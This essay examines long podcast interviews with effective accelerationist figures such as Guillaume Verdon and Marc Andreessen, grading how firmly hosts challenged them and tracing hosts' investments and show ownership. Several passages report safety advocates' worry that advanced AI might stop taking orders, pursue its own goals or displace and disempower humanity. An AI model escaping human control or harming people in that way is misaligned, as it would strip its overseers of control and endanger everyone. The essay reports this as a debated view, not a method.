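# Long podcast interviews with effective accelerationist leaders

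## Effective accelerationism, its leaders and the long interview

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. It holds that faster technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence, is the right course for humanity. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as a danger to human survival, and e/acc's supporters see themselves as a counterweight to that view. They call people who warn of catastrophe "doomers" and people who want slower development "decels", short for decelerationists. Since 2023 the movement's best-known founder, Guillaume Verdon, and its most prominent ally, the investor Marc Andreessen, have argued their case in podcast interviews. Some of these run close to three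 hours, which gives hosts ample time to test their guests' claims.

### What the movement claims

Verdon and a co-founder set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in July 2022 under the pen names Jezos and bayeslord (2022). They start from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an energy source tends towards arrangements that absorb and dissipate energy well, and they treat life, intelligence, companies and states as successive products of that tendency. On this view, a market economy is also a form of intelligence, because it moves resources to the organisations that serve civilisation's growth.

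The founders therefore argue that regulators see only part of a chaotic system and model it crudely, and that a hierarchy fails badly once somebody corrupts the people at the top. They think competition works better because it preserves variety. They cite Ronald Fisher's theorem in population genetics, which ties the speed at which a population adapts to how much its members differ in fitness. So when a technology such as AI appears, they think the market should find the uses for it, and that heavy regulation only delays them.

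Some of these views go well beyond the usual case for free markets. The notes urge readers to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, and profess no particular loyalty to biology. Verdon considers himself a post-humanist and thinks consciousness will have to move into non-biological machinery to reach the stars. A reader replied beneath the post with a parable about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Even if nature does tend in some direction, that gives nobody a reason to help it along. The notes come closest to answering this objection when they argue that humans would never have evolved if earlier species had feared their successors, but that argument will mostly persuade readers who already side with the successors.

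The movement's claim that acceleration is inevitable is also in some tension with its activism. In a summary of their creed reported by The Free Press in December 2023, the founders tell people to stop fighting, since they cannot stop the acceleration and might as well embrace it. Yet Verdon thinks pessimism is damaging because he regards it as a hyperstition, a belief that helps to bring about what it predicts. If nobody can stop the acceleration, it should not need protection from pessimists. When pressed on this kind of certainty in December 2023, Verdon made a much weaker but more defensible claim than the founders' slogan. He described the physics as a statistical statement about the future and denied that civilisation runs on "stiff rails", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*.

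The practical programme is easier to pin down. In the same interview the host, Lex Fridman, read out four goals from an e/acc blog post:

- more energy, at first from nuclear fission
- growth in population and in the economy
- artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI as capable as a human across the board
- transport to other planets and stars

On AI safety, Verdon thinks that whoever deploys a system should be liable for what it does, and that customers will refuse to buy unreliable products. He fears regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

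### The founders, their ally and their critics

Verdon is a physicist from Montreal who worked on quantum computing and machine learning at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Towards the end of his time there, he opened an anonymous account, @BasedBeffJezos, to try out ideas without answering for them under his own name. He also founded Extropic, a start-up that designs AI hardware based on thermodynamics, so he has a commercial interest in how fast AI develops and who is allowed to build it. He holds no office in e/acc. He says the movement has no formal organisation and that anyone who dislikes part of it is free to start a rival version.

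Bayeslord, the pseudonymous co-founder, wrote the notes with Verdon and co-hosted the early broadcasts. Nobody had published Bayeslord's real name by late December 2023, and Verdon told Fridman he hoped nobody ever would. Bayeslord has tried to correct the impression that e/acc opposes all safety work. In a post quoted in *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's sympathetic early 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, Bayeslord called reliability engineering valuable and added that the "apocalyptoids" and the power-hungry should lose.

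Andreessen helped create Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and now runs a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. He is better described as a techno-optimist, who shares e/acc's main conclusions about AI and growth without necessarily belonging to the movement. He is still close to it. He added "e/acc" to his profile on X (formerly Twitter), and he listed leading e/acc figures among the "patron saints" in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023.

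AI safety advocates think this programme could get everyone killed. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who donates to safety work, gave The Free Press the general argument that an AI much smarter than people will beat them whatever its goal is, so the exact method doesn't matter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, initially signed by more than a thousand people, that asked laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

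The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, makes the more personal charge that Verdon supports actions he expects to kill all humans, and is fine with this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, likewise thought that he and Verdon agreed about which actions lead to which outcomes and differed only over whether those outcomes were good. Several commenters under the essay disputed that reading, and the notes give them some support. The notes predict that conscious intelligence will outcompete unconscious "zombie" forms, and one commenter's friend called e/acc an "alignment by default" philosophy, based on trust that markets will not favour an AI that destroys its own customers. If that is right, the disagreement is partly a factual one about whether competition preserves anything humans would value. Another commenter pointed out that neither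 side had offered much evidence about zombies. Mowshowitz estimates that perhaps 15 percent of self-described e/acc supporters hold the view he ascribes to Verdon.

### From anonymous account to named guest

Verdon spoke to audiences long before his identity was public. In May 2022 he and Bayeslord began hosting conversations on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio feature. The first ones drew fewer than ten listeners, but by the end of 2023 they drew up to 10,000, The Free Press reported. Andreessen joined one in early 2023. A volunteer transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), opens with Verdon explaining that thinking about where life and intelligence were heading had pulled him out of nihilism. In a Space that March, the musician Grimes, a friendly listener, objected to the founders' tone and warned them that they were frightening people at non-profits into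 lobbying for regulation. The founders also appeared on podcasts under their pen names, including Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, where Nathan Labenz, who hosts his own podcast about AI, took part as a critic.

Forbes ended Verdon's anonymity on Friday 1 December 2023, in an article by the reporter Emily Baker-White. Recordings of him speaking as Beff Jezos had helped to identify him. Forensic specialists at the University of Colorado Denver compared them with recordings of Verdon and confirmed the match. When Fridman suggested that he had been identified mainly through the voice comparison, Verdon agreed, and added that the journalists had gone through company filings and his private Facebook account. They also contacted his investors, who warned him that the story was coming. He then confirmed publicly that he was Beff Jezos because, he said, "they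 had me cornered".

Fridman said he had thought "doxxing" meant exposing where somebody lives. Verdon used the word for any disclosure of an identity that the person wants to keep private, and so did Mike Solana, who attacked Forbes the next day in Pirate Wires (2023). Solana dismissed the quarrel over definitions as a way of avoiding the moral question. He wrote that emails he had seen showed Baker-White and her editors had judged the disclosure to be in the public interest, which he found absurd for an account with 50,000 followers.

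People who thought Verdon was wrong about AI took his side on this. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had been through something similar, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 305* that he would avoid linking to Forbes for at least a year and never give its journalists an interview. Mowshowitz also condemned the article and said he had seen nobody defend it. But Solana mentions that Alex Konrad, a Forbes journalist who contributed to the piece, had defended it on X.

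Verdon defends anonymity on the grounds that it lets people judge ideas apart from the status of whoever has them, and that a named critic of powerful companies is easier to pressure. Both points are reasonable. But he also told Fridman that executives at AI companies cared a great deal about what his community thought of their moves, which makes it harder to argue that his account was too minor to be of public interest.

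The exposure did not harm Verdon's public profile. He announced Extropic and its $14.1 million of seed funding, which Mowshowitz thought was exactly the right move. A week after the article, he gave his own account on Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023). Fridman released their interview on 29 December, and a day later Fortune (2023) published a news story about one passage, a defence of billionaires.

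### Why the movement turned to long interviews

About two hours into Verdon's interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (1:58 to 2:01 in the transcript), Fridman asked whether humour and memes lower the rigour of a discussion. Verdon answered that they served as camouflage in the early days. The founders put what he called deep truths into jokes, partly to deter status-conscious opponents, who would look undignified arguing with a cartoon frog. They also designed posts to spread well under the platforms' algorithms. But he said social media rewards polarisation and is poorly suited to serious discussion. The movement had now grown large enough for "serious debates and serious conversations", so he and his allies were considering more of both, at length.

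This account slightly oversimplifies the movement's history. Long conversations on Spaces ran alongside the memes from the start, and Forbes, not Verdon, decided when he would begin to appear under his own name.

Mowshowitz, an opponent, reports that in December 2023 Verdon refused to debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, even live and without a moderator, although he had earlier been keen to appear on Patel's show as a guest. Verdon had also backed out of a debate with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, though he had agreed to one with another safety advocate, Connor Leahy. In an interview, unlike in a debate, the host is largely responsible for raising objections.

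### The appearances

Verdon's later hosts varied in how openly they took his side. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale tells his audience that the movement "resonates with us", but he also promises the best version of the arguments against it. Steve Hsu, a professor of theoretical physics, interviewed Verdon for Manifold in a session recorded jointly with the makers of the documentary *Machine God*. Andreessen returned to Fridman's show to discuss politics and technology, and the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen* contains the full conversation. A dash in the table marks an unconfirmed detail.

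| Date | Guest | Show and host | Length | Critic present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 (transcript dated 3 March) | Verdon, Bayeslord, Andreessen | Twitter Space (diyhpl.us) | – | – |
| Before December 2023 | Verdon, Bayeslord | Moment of Zen, Erik Torenberg and Dan Romero | over 1 h 24 min | Yes, Nathan Labenz |
| Summer 2023 | Andreessen | Lex Fridman | – | No |
| Summer 2023 | Andreessen | Sam Harris | – | Yes, the host |
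| 8 December 2023 | Verdon, Bayeslord | Upstream, Erik Torenberg | – | Yes, Nathan Labenz |
| 29 December 2023 | Verdon | Lex Fridman Podcast | 2 h 53 min | No |
| After 1 December 2023 | Verdon | American Optimist, Lonsdale | 36 min | No |
| 2025 | Andreessen | Lex Fridman Podcast | – | No |
| July 2026 | Verdon | Manifold, Steve Hsu | over 1 h 28 min | No |

Andreessen also spoke to Joe Rogan and Bari Weiss in late 2024. In most of these conversations, only the host could challenge a claim.

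### Grading a host's response

A four-point challenge scale grades what a host does after a guest makes a claim, so that hosts' responses can be compared. It does not measure whether the claim was true or the objection was good. All the examples come from Fridman's interview with Verdon.

| Grade | What the host does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agrees or changes the subject | Verdon says the laws of physics make a better future statistically likely. Fridman calls his remarks "really interesting" and moves on to the Forbes article (0:17:27). |
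| 1 | Asks for clarification | Verdon says e/acc wants the "techno-capital memetic machine" to become self-aware. Fridman asks him to define each word (1:48:33). |
| 2 | Objects once | Verdon says the market will exercise caution. Fridman replies that markets suffer from poor information, manipulation and bad faith, hears the answer and turns to another topic (0:57:21). |
| 3 | Presses the objection after the answer, or brings contrary evidence | Verdon calls the future too chaotic for anyone to estimate p(doom), the probability that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Fridman points to nuclear weapons and human history as grounds for a rough judgement (1:01:23), then comes back to ask whether an AI could itself become a dictator (1:04:43). |

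The grades rest on one reading of the transcripts, and another reader might grade some exchanges differently. Grades 2 and 3 are the hardest to distinguish. Shortly before his objection about markets, Fridman had raised the unintended consequences of AI (0:55:40) and asked whether there was any argument for caution (0:56:58). A reader who treats those three turns as one objection, pursued through two evasive answers, would give the exchange a 3.

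## Shows hosted by technology investors: Moment of Zen and American Optimist

Some of e/acc's long conversations took place entirely among people who agreed with one another. In early 2023, Verdon and Bayeslord held a Twitter Space with Andreessen, in which Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, asked many of the questions. The diyhpl.us transcript consists of typed notes, so its wording is approximate, but it is still a useful baseline for how the founders argued when nobody was trying to refute them.

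### Andreessen and the founders among allies

Andreessen described himself as an "un-ironic accelerationist". He argued that stagnation has been the main problem of the past fifty years, and that when an economy barely grows, politics turns into a fight over who gets what. He then asked whether this was e/acc, and Verdon replied, "Nailed it." Andreessen said they were in "violent agreement" and suggested looking for something to disagree about, but they found very little.

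They came closest to the most important objection to e/acc when Andreessen summarised Nick Land, a philosopher associated with an earlier form of accelerationism. In Land's view, markets and technology form a single machine with its own goals, and people end up as its servants. Masad added that the machine might not work for humanity's benefit. AI safety advocates fear much the same thing about advanced AI. But after a long digression about Marx, Masad said that e/acc sees capitalism as something that "keeps giving", Andreessen agreed that it was good, and they moved on. Neither founder explained why a machine with its own goals would keep serving people once it no longer needed them.

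Bayeslord made a more developed argument about openness. Somebody had just leaked the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of Llama, a language model from Facebook's parent company, and Andreessen asked what would follow. Bayeslord was more worried about companies that keep powerful models to themselves. If everyone else is unprepared for what such models can do, Bayeslord argued, anyone who builds one for malicious purposes gains a large advantage. Wide release would let people and institutions adapt to each new ability as it appeared. Bayeslord called this "alpha dissipation", after "alpha", the investors' term for an edge over the market. This is a genuine safety argument, but nobody asked about the two conditions it depends on, which are that defenders adapt about as quickly as attackers and that no single attack does irreversible damage.

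Andreessen compared people who write about AI risk with Lenin, who spent decades publishing articles that hardly anyone read until the German government sent him back to Russia with money in 1917. Andreessen concluded that people should beware of "scribblers" with a complete philosophy and of governments that back them. He thought the European Union might be receptive to such ideas because its regulators already follow the precautionary principle, though he said he was not predicting this. Lenin's case does show that obscure writers sometimes gain power. But the analogy applies equally to e/acc, whose founders had also published a theory of civilisation and were now explaining it to one of the best-connected investors in technology. It also has no bearing on whether the warnings about AI are correct.

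The hosts also left factual claims unchallenged. Verdon said that American states, by each choosing their own COVID policy, had found the best balance much faster than China and had limited the damage to the economy. He described this as a balance between "appeasing worried people" and growth, and did not mention deaths. Bayeslord loosely paraphrased the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" as recommending a global panopticon and a world government. Bostrom argues only that if some future discovery would make it easy to devastate civilisation, preventing this would require far stronger policing and global governance.

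The conversation also touched on Verdon's business. Bayeslord thought limits on AI chips were the greatest threat to acceleration because the supply chain is so fragile. Verdon feared that Nvidia might one day sell only to approved organisations, and said he wanted to build computing hardware that does not rely on the existing supply chain. This fits the business of Extropic, which he announced that December. He was still anonymous at the time of the Space, so few listeners could have known about his commercial plans or taken them into account when judging his argument.

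Andreessen's most probing question was what might turn the dispute over AI violent. He said he had been a visible figure in technology during Ted Kaczynski's bombing campaign and had not opened physical mail since. He argued that somebody who truly believes the world is about to end would do anything to prevent it. Bayeslord responded by disavowing all violence in e/acc's name. Most of Andreessen's and Masad's other questions would score a 1 on the challenge scale, because they invited the founders to say more without disputing what they had said.

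### Nathan Labenz on Moment of Zen

On 11 March 2023 the founders appeared on Moment of Zen, which Erik Torenberg hosted with Dan Romero. Torenberg is an investor and the founder of the podcast network Turpentine. This time Nathan Labenz joined them to argue for AI safety. The episode lasted 2 hours 11 minutes, according to mypodcastdata's *Explore every episode of "Moment of Zen"*.

The founders had 56 minutes to present e/acc before the first chapter devoted to objections, according to the chapter list that Moment of Zen published. Those minutes cover e/acc's principles, transhumanism, how e/acc differs from effective altruism, and why AI safety is "the wrong frame". A ten-minute chapter on pushing back against e/acc follows, and then 18 minutes on the case for AI safety. Together these chapters take up about a fifth of the episode. Some later chapters may also contain disagreement. At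 the two-hour mark, for example, the panel spent nine minutes on whether people are now in the position of Neanderthals before modern humans arrived. Safety advocates often use this comparison because a more capable species can displace a less capable one without meaning it any harm.

The chapter titles do not show which objections Labenz raised or how well the founders answered them. His views are clearer in *Nathan Labenz on recent AI breakthroughs* (2024), an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin from the following winter. Labenz said he agreed with 80 or even 90 percent of Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He regretted the lack of nuclear power and wanted self-driving cars sooner, since human drivers already kill many people. He argued that a self-driving car can only do one thing and will not "start doing science one day by surprise". He considered a system that can do science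 and pursue long-range goals of any kind an entirely different matter.

This objection is harder for e/acc to answer than a general plea for caution. The founders and Andreessen rely heavily on the history of technology, in which growth and invention have made people much better off. Labenz accepts that history but denies that it is much of a guide to machines that could act on goals of their own. To answer him, the founders would have to explain why such machines should be expected to remain under human control or treat people well. Labenz may not have put the point this way in March 2023, but he was well placed to make it because he shared many of their other opinions.

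He was also working with the hosts. The notes to an earlier episode, Moment of Zen's *The AI moment, AI vs crypto*, mention him introducing "our new upcoming AI podcast", The Cognitive Revolution. That probably made it easier for Torenberg to invite a critic and for the founders to accept one. It may also have made the criticism gentler than an outsider's would have been. Andreessen recommended the episode on the day it appeared and praised its "superb quality" (upcarta, 2023), perhaps because he thought the debate was fair or that his side had won.

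### What the founders said when somebody disagreed

The Twitter Space that the founders held with the musician Grimes at almost the same time is better evidence of how they responded to a critic. In diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), Bayeslord mentioned "the moment of zen podcast we just did" and said there was nothing wrong with alignment work, meaning research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Bayeslord also supported interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and praised the AI company Anthropic's work on it. Verdon said the founders were "probably more pro-alignment than a lot of the doomers" and that, as an engineer, he naturally wanted AI to work for people.

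In the Space with Andreessen, Masad had been delighted that AI was "inherently uncontrollable", and Verdon had told developers to stop "neutering" their models. A listener who heard only that conversation would have had a much harsher impression of the movement. The founders had more reason to spell out their concessions when someone present was likely to ask for them. But the difference does not prove that critics changed anyone's mind, since Bayeslord claimed to have defended alignment work in many earlier Spaces, and the remark about uncontrollable AI was Masad's. Grimes said that a podcast excerpt Bayeslord had sent her was much closer to her own views than the founders' posts had led her to expect.

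She also raised substantive objections, though she repeatedly said that she did not know enough about AI. When Masad praised the release of models that could run on a laptop, she replied that a few days without disaster proved very little. She said that about a year had passed between someone leaking her address and a person coming to her house to kill her. She worried about giving very powerful tools to the small share of people who are psychopaths. Bayeslord mentioned the timing of releases and companies' wish to protect their investments, then steered the discussion back to communication without answering the objection.

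Later Verdon argued that people need not choose which technologies to accelerate, because capitalism would allocate resources among them. Grimes objected that capitalism is not intelligent. When Verdon replied that it is a form of AI, she said that some forms of intelligence are very stupid, and cited mass extinctions as evidence that evolution does not assemble life well. A host who challenged him this way would earn a 3. Verdon had said that the same principle lies behind both markets and evolution, so her reply addressed a central part of his theory. Bayeslord seems to have answered that departures from the average rate of growth are nothing to worry about, but a species can die out during one.

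Verdon's best example in that conversation supports the other side. He said that when the physicists building the atomic bomb wondered whether it might set the sky on fire, they "did the math". He meant that people who predict an AI catastrophe have no comparable calculation. Nobody in the Space pointed out that the physicists did their calculation before they tested the bomb, and that many AI safety advocates are asking developers to do something similar.

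### The same panel after the Forbes article

Verdon returned to Moment of Zen on 4 December 2023, three days after Forbes identified him, and Labenz was again on the panel. Torenberg appears to have released the same conversation four days later on his other show, Upstream. The chapter list there begins with the Forbes story and anonymity, then moves to the centralisation of AI, "decels and the rebellion", cryptocurrency and Extropic's hardware. It has no chapter on objections to e/acc or on the case for AI safety.

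Nouns News' *Who Is Beff Jezos?* gives a fuller account of the episode, but it is an automated summary that repeatedly misspells e/acc and refers to Verdon as a woman, so it is only a rough guide. By this account, the hosts did not invite Labenz to comment until about an hour and a half into the conversation, when they were also checking how much time remained for questions. The discussion then turned to what AI would do in the near future and how it might disrupt the economy.

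Labenz could have pressed Verdon on several claims. Verdon warned that if governments let only a few companies serve AI models, those companies would control what the models may say, and he saw open-source AI as protection against this. He also predicted that people would command fleets of AI systems, like executives whose companies leave most of the execution to machines. That prediction assumes the machines will keep taking orders, which safety advocates doubt. Verdon described Extropic's goal as enabling AI to perceive, predict and control the world at every scale. Neither the summary nor the chapter list shows anyone asking who would control the AI.

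The December episode probably did not seriously test e/acc's claims about AI, even though a capable critic was present throughout. This was understandable, since the Forbes article was news and the audience wanted to hear Verdon's side. But inviting a critic means little if the hosts have planned a conversation about something else. In March, by contrast, Labenz's case had its own place in the programme.

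### Joe Lonsdale's "Accelerate or Die!"

Joe Lonsdale interviewed Verdon for 36 minutes on American Optimist, with no critic present. In his written introduction, Lonsdale argues that societies work towards the stories they tell about themselves, that science fiction's dystopian turn soured the public on technology, and that e/acc is "the antidote". His argument is very close to Verdon's idea that pessimism helps to bring about what it predicts, so Lonsdale had accepted one of his guest's main premises before the interview began.

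Lonsdale supports it with some doubtful history. He writes that science fiction was especially inspiring fifty years ago, and that it was no coincidence that the space age followed. But astronauts had already made their last Moon landing by about 1973, fifty years before the interview. Fiction can plausibly inspire engineers, but gloomier films may equally have reflected a loss of confidence that had other causes, such as pollution or the threat of nuclear war.

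Lonsdale promised his audience the best arguments against e/acc, but his notes don't include those arguments or Verdon's replies, so they offer no basis for judging particular exchanges. The interview lasted a little over half an hour and also covered e/acc's first principles and its compatibility with religion and other ethical systems, so there can't have been much time for follow-up questions.

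A friendly host can sometimes state objections well, because the guest is less likely to treat them as an attack. But Lonsdale had also approached AI from the optimists' side in an earlier episode, *Marc Andreessen and the Case for AI Optimism*, where he asked what "AI doomsayers" get wrong. That question leaves out the possibility that they are right about something.

### The hosts' financial interests

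Several of the people asking questions had money in AI or in companies that would benefit from its growth. Masad had the clearest link to Verdon. Extropic (2023) listed him among its individual investors when it announced its seed funding on 4 December, the day of Verdon's second appearance on Moment of Zen. He had helped lead the conversation with Andreessen and had taken the founders' side against Grimes nine months earlier. It is unclear whether he had already invested when those conversations took place, or whether they helped persuade him to invest.

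*Erik Torenberg*, a profile on the website of his current employer, a16z, lists early investments in Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, and Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles. Lonsdale co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir and founded the venture firm 8VC, as a Hoover Institution interviewer noted when introducing him.

| Person | Part in the conversations | Interests in technology | On Extropic's published list of seed investors? |
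|---|---|---|---|
| Amjad Masad | Questioner in the Space with Andreessen; argued on the founders' side in the Space with Grimes | Runs Replit, which offers AI coding tools | Yes |
| Marc Andreessen | Guest in one Space | Co-founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz | No |
| Erik Torenberg | Host of Moment of Zen and Upstream | Early investor in Scale AI and Applied Intuition | No |
| Joe Lonsdale | Host of American Optimist | Co-founded Palantir and founded 8VC | No |

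A "no" in the last column is weak evidence, because Extropic's list of investors covers only the seed round and ends with "many more". The list does not name Andreessen Horowitz or 8VC among the participating funds, and Torenberg and Lonsdale may well have had no stake in Verdon's company. They would still have had reason to welcome his message, because light regulation and enthusiasm for AI benefit most technology investors.

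Investing and broadcasting overlapped in smaller ways too. In an advertisement in later notes for the March episode of Moment of Zen, the speaker recommends the compliance company Secureframe, discloses an investment in it, and says the same advice goes to "all my portfolio companies". Shopify sponsored the December conversation on Upstream, and Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, was another of Extropic's individual investors. Shopify advertises on many podcasts, so this overlap more likely reflects how small the world of technology investing is than an attempt to influence the interview.

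### Who came to own the shows

In April 2025 Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) bought Torenberg's podcast network, Turpentine, and made him a general partner. Torenberg confirmed this in *Joining a16z* and promised that the shows would continue. Turpentine had produced Upstream, so the network that broadcast Verdon's account of the Forbes affair now belongs to the firm of Andreessen, his most prominent ally.

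The purchase came more than a year after those interviews and cannot have shaped them, but the firm's relationship with Torenberg is older. Chowdhry (2025), in *a16z Acquires Turpentine And Names Erik Torenberg As Partner*, reports that the firm got to know Torenberg through its 2014 investment in Product Hunt, where he worked. Andreessen said he and Torenberg talked almost daily in group chats and had invested together several times.

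Andreessen Horowitz has been open about wanting podcasts to help its investing. Chowdhry notes that the firm often calls itself a media company that makes its money through investing. In its announcement, the firm credited Torenberg with building media that help founders and "give an edge for investing". In an interview on 22 April 2025, according to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Erik Torenberg joins Andreessen Horowitz as GP to lead media strategy* (2025), Torenberg was sceptical of media companies that raise venture capital but liked the idea of a venture firm producing content to find investments.

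A show that benefits its owner by attracting founders does not need to provoke outrage to sell advertisements, and its hosts often know their subject well. But its owner has a reason to keep founders happy, and few founders would enjoy a hostile interview. Labenz noticed a similar incentive in Andreessen's rhetoric, telling Wiblin that extreme statements might help a venture firm attract ambitious founders while making politicians more inclined to regulate.

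Torenberg gave that April interview on TBPN, a daily talk show about technology that OpenAI bought a year later, on 2 April 2026. Simo (2026), in *OpenAI acquires TBPN*, told OpenAI's staff that the show's team would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions. Tubefilter's *TBPN makes millions by covering Silicon Valley like ‘SportsCenter’* (2026) reported that the hosts had announced an "Editorial Independence Covenant" that limits OpenAI's influence on coverage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not expect the hosts to "go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026).

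Other parts of Simo's message are harder to reconcile with independence. The TBPN team reports to Chris Lehane, a former political strategist, and Simo also wanted to use the hosts' talent for marketing and communications outside the show. The hosts welcomed the chance to move "from commentary to real impact". People who help a company explain its products may find it awkward to criticise those products on air, even if their contract allows it.

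The reported price also suggests that OpenAI wanted more than a profitable programme. Neither side disclosed the price, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires tech industry podcast company TBPN* (2026) cites a Financial Times source who put it in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". TBPN expected a little over $30 million in advertising revenue that year. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) describes the show's following as small but influential in Silicon Valley.

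A commentary in Fortune (2026) partly defended such deals. It called the conflict of interest a valid concern, but said that nobody objects when one media company buys another and that audiences stay with sources they trust. It argued that the more important change was that OpenAI was now closer to where people form their opinions. The point about double standards is fair, since newspaper owners have business interests too. It is less reassuring about TBPN, because AI companies are among the show's main subjects and one of them now pays its hosts.

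Lonsdale defends his own show more straightforwardly, presenting *American Optimist* as an alternative to the fear and cynicism of the mainstream media. He believes that "hope should dominate our discourse". Listeners therefore know to expect an optimistic view, and those who also follow more critical coverage may benefit from hearing the optimists' best case. People who hear only the friendly shows don't get that balance. A hopeful host can also still challenge a guest. Labenz was enthusiastic about most new technology but wanted to argue about the part he thought could go badly wrong. Torenberg, whose business interests were much the same in March as in December 2023, gave him time to do so once.

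## Marc Andreessen with Lex Fridman and with Sam Harris, summer 2023

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), a 7,000-word essay published on 6 June 2023, argued that AI could improve almost everything people care about and that the fear of it killing everyone rests on a basic confusion. Andreessen defended the essay on several podcasts over the next few weeks. His interview with Lex Fridman came out on 22 June. Six days later he appeared on Making Sense, the podcast of Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author who had been warning about advanced AI for years. Andreessen made nearly the same case on both shows, so these interviews are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of how a techno-optimist fares with different hosts.

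### The essay

Andreessen starts from the finding that more intelligent people tend to do better in almost every part of life, from income to health. He expects AI to extend that advantage to everyone. Every child would have an endlessly patient tutor, every scientist a tireless collaborator, and every political leader a better adviser. He also expects AI to reduce deaths in war, because commanders make terrible decisions under pressure and with poor information.

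Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, replied that governments at war often want to kill a great many people, and that AI would help them do that too. This is a problem for the whole optimistic case. Intelligence helps people get what they want, so whether everyone benefits from more of it depends on what they want and whose plans conflict.

In the essay, Andreessen thinks every important technology has set off a moral panic, and that AI is the latest example. He divides AI's critics into two groups, using economists' terms from the history of Prohibition. "Baptists" sincerely believe that new rules will prevent a disaster, while "bootleggers" support the rules because they expect to profit from them. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, citing the 2010 banking reform, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" but left them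 bigger. In AI, he thinks the bootleggers are chief executives seeking regulatory capture that would hurt start-ups and open-source developers.

Andreessen had a political purpose in writing "Why AI will save the world". He said that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

Andreessen concedes that attacking people's motives does not refute them, and he promises to consider their arguments on the merits. He does this only briefly for the risk of extinction before returning to motives. He suggests that some AI researchers exaggerate the danger to make their own work seem important, that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", and that the movement resembles a cult.

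Andreessen's point about pay has some merit, but it applies at least as strongly to him. His firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to figures from The Information that TIME repeated. He also sat on the board of Meta, which develops the Llama models. Anyone who discounts warnings from people paid by think tanks has the same reason to discount reassurances from AI investors, but would still need to answer both sides' arguments.

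### Two different programmes

The episode with Fridman was a wide-ranging conversation about Andreessen's life and work. It lasted 3 hours 16 minutes, according to the listing for the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marc Andreessen* (2023). The podcast's chapter list begins with Google Search, followed by journalism, the history of web browsers and Steve Jobs. The essay comes up after an hour and a half. After eight minutes on its main thesis, a chapter called "Dangers of AI" takes up 30 minutes, or about 15 percent of the episode. Later chapters cover misinformation, the economy and China.

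Harris devoted the whole episode to AI. *Debating the Future of AI* (Harris, 2023) lists topics including the importance of intelligence, the significance of evolution, the alignment problem, war, dangerous information and regulation. Listeners could expect a disagreement from the title.

| | Lex Fridman | Sam Harris |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 22 June 2023 | 28 June 2023 |
| Length | 3 h 16 min | 2 h 1 min |
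| Subject | Andreessen's career, the internet, AI | AI |
| Time set aside for AI's dangers | One chapter of 30 minutes, plus related chapters | Much of the episode |
| Host's earlier record on AI risk | Had interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky at length in March 2023 | Had warned of the danger in a 2016 TED talk |
| Andreessen's interests named in the episode notes | His venture firm | His venture firm, nine of its companies on whose boards he sat, and Meta |

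Outlines like these show which topics each host made time for, but not who challenged whom, so they can't be used to grade individual exchanges on the challenge scale. They do suggest that Harris had more opportunity to challenge Andreessen. A host with half an hour for the dangers of AI can raise several objections or pursue one or two through a series of answers, but will struggle to do both.

Fridman was clearly well disposed towards Andreessen, but sympathy does not explain all of this. When Andreessen returned in 2025, the podcast introduced him as a "visionary tech leader", and Fridman began by asking about the best possible future. But Fridman had also interviewed Yudkowsky for more than three hours three months before Andreessen's first appearance, so he knew the case for catastrophe well. He may have kept the dangers to one chapter because Andreessen had helped to invent the web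 browser and the audience wanted to hear about that.

The hosts also differed in expertise and funding. Fridman's episode had three sponsors, while Harris relied mainly on subscribers. Andreessen was probably more practised at answering objections by the time he spoke to Harris, although the episodes may not have been recorded in the order they were released.

Andreessen gave a third interview in the same weeks, to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, published by Stratechery as *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*. Thompson told readers that he generally shared Andreessen's view of AI and had pushed him to flesh out a few arguments. He admitted that some readers might not find this satisfactory. Questions of that kind would usually score only 1 on the challenge scale.

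### Can a machine that is not alive have goals?

Andreessen's central claim is that the fear of AI deciding to kill humanity is a "category error", meaning that it gives one kind of thing a property that only another kind can have. He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it is not alive, and it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

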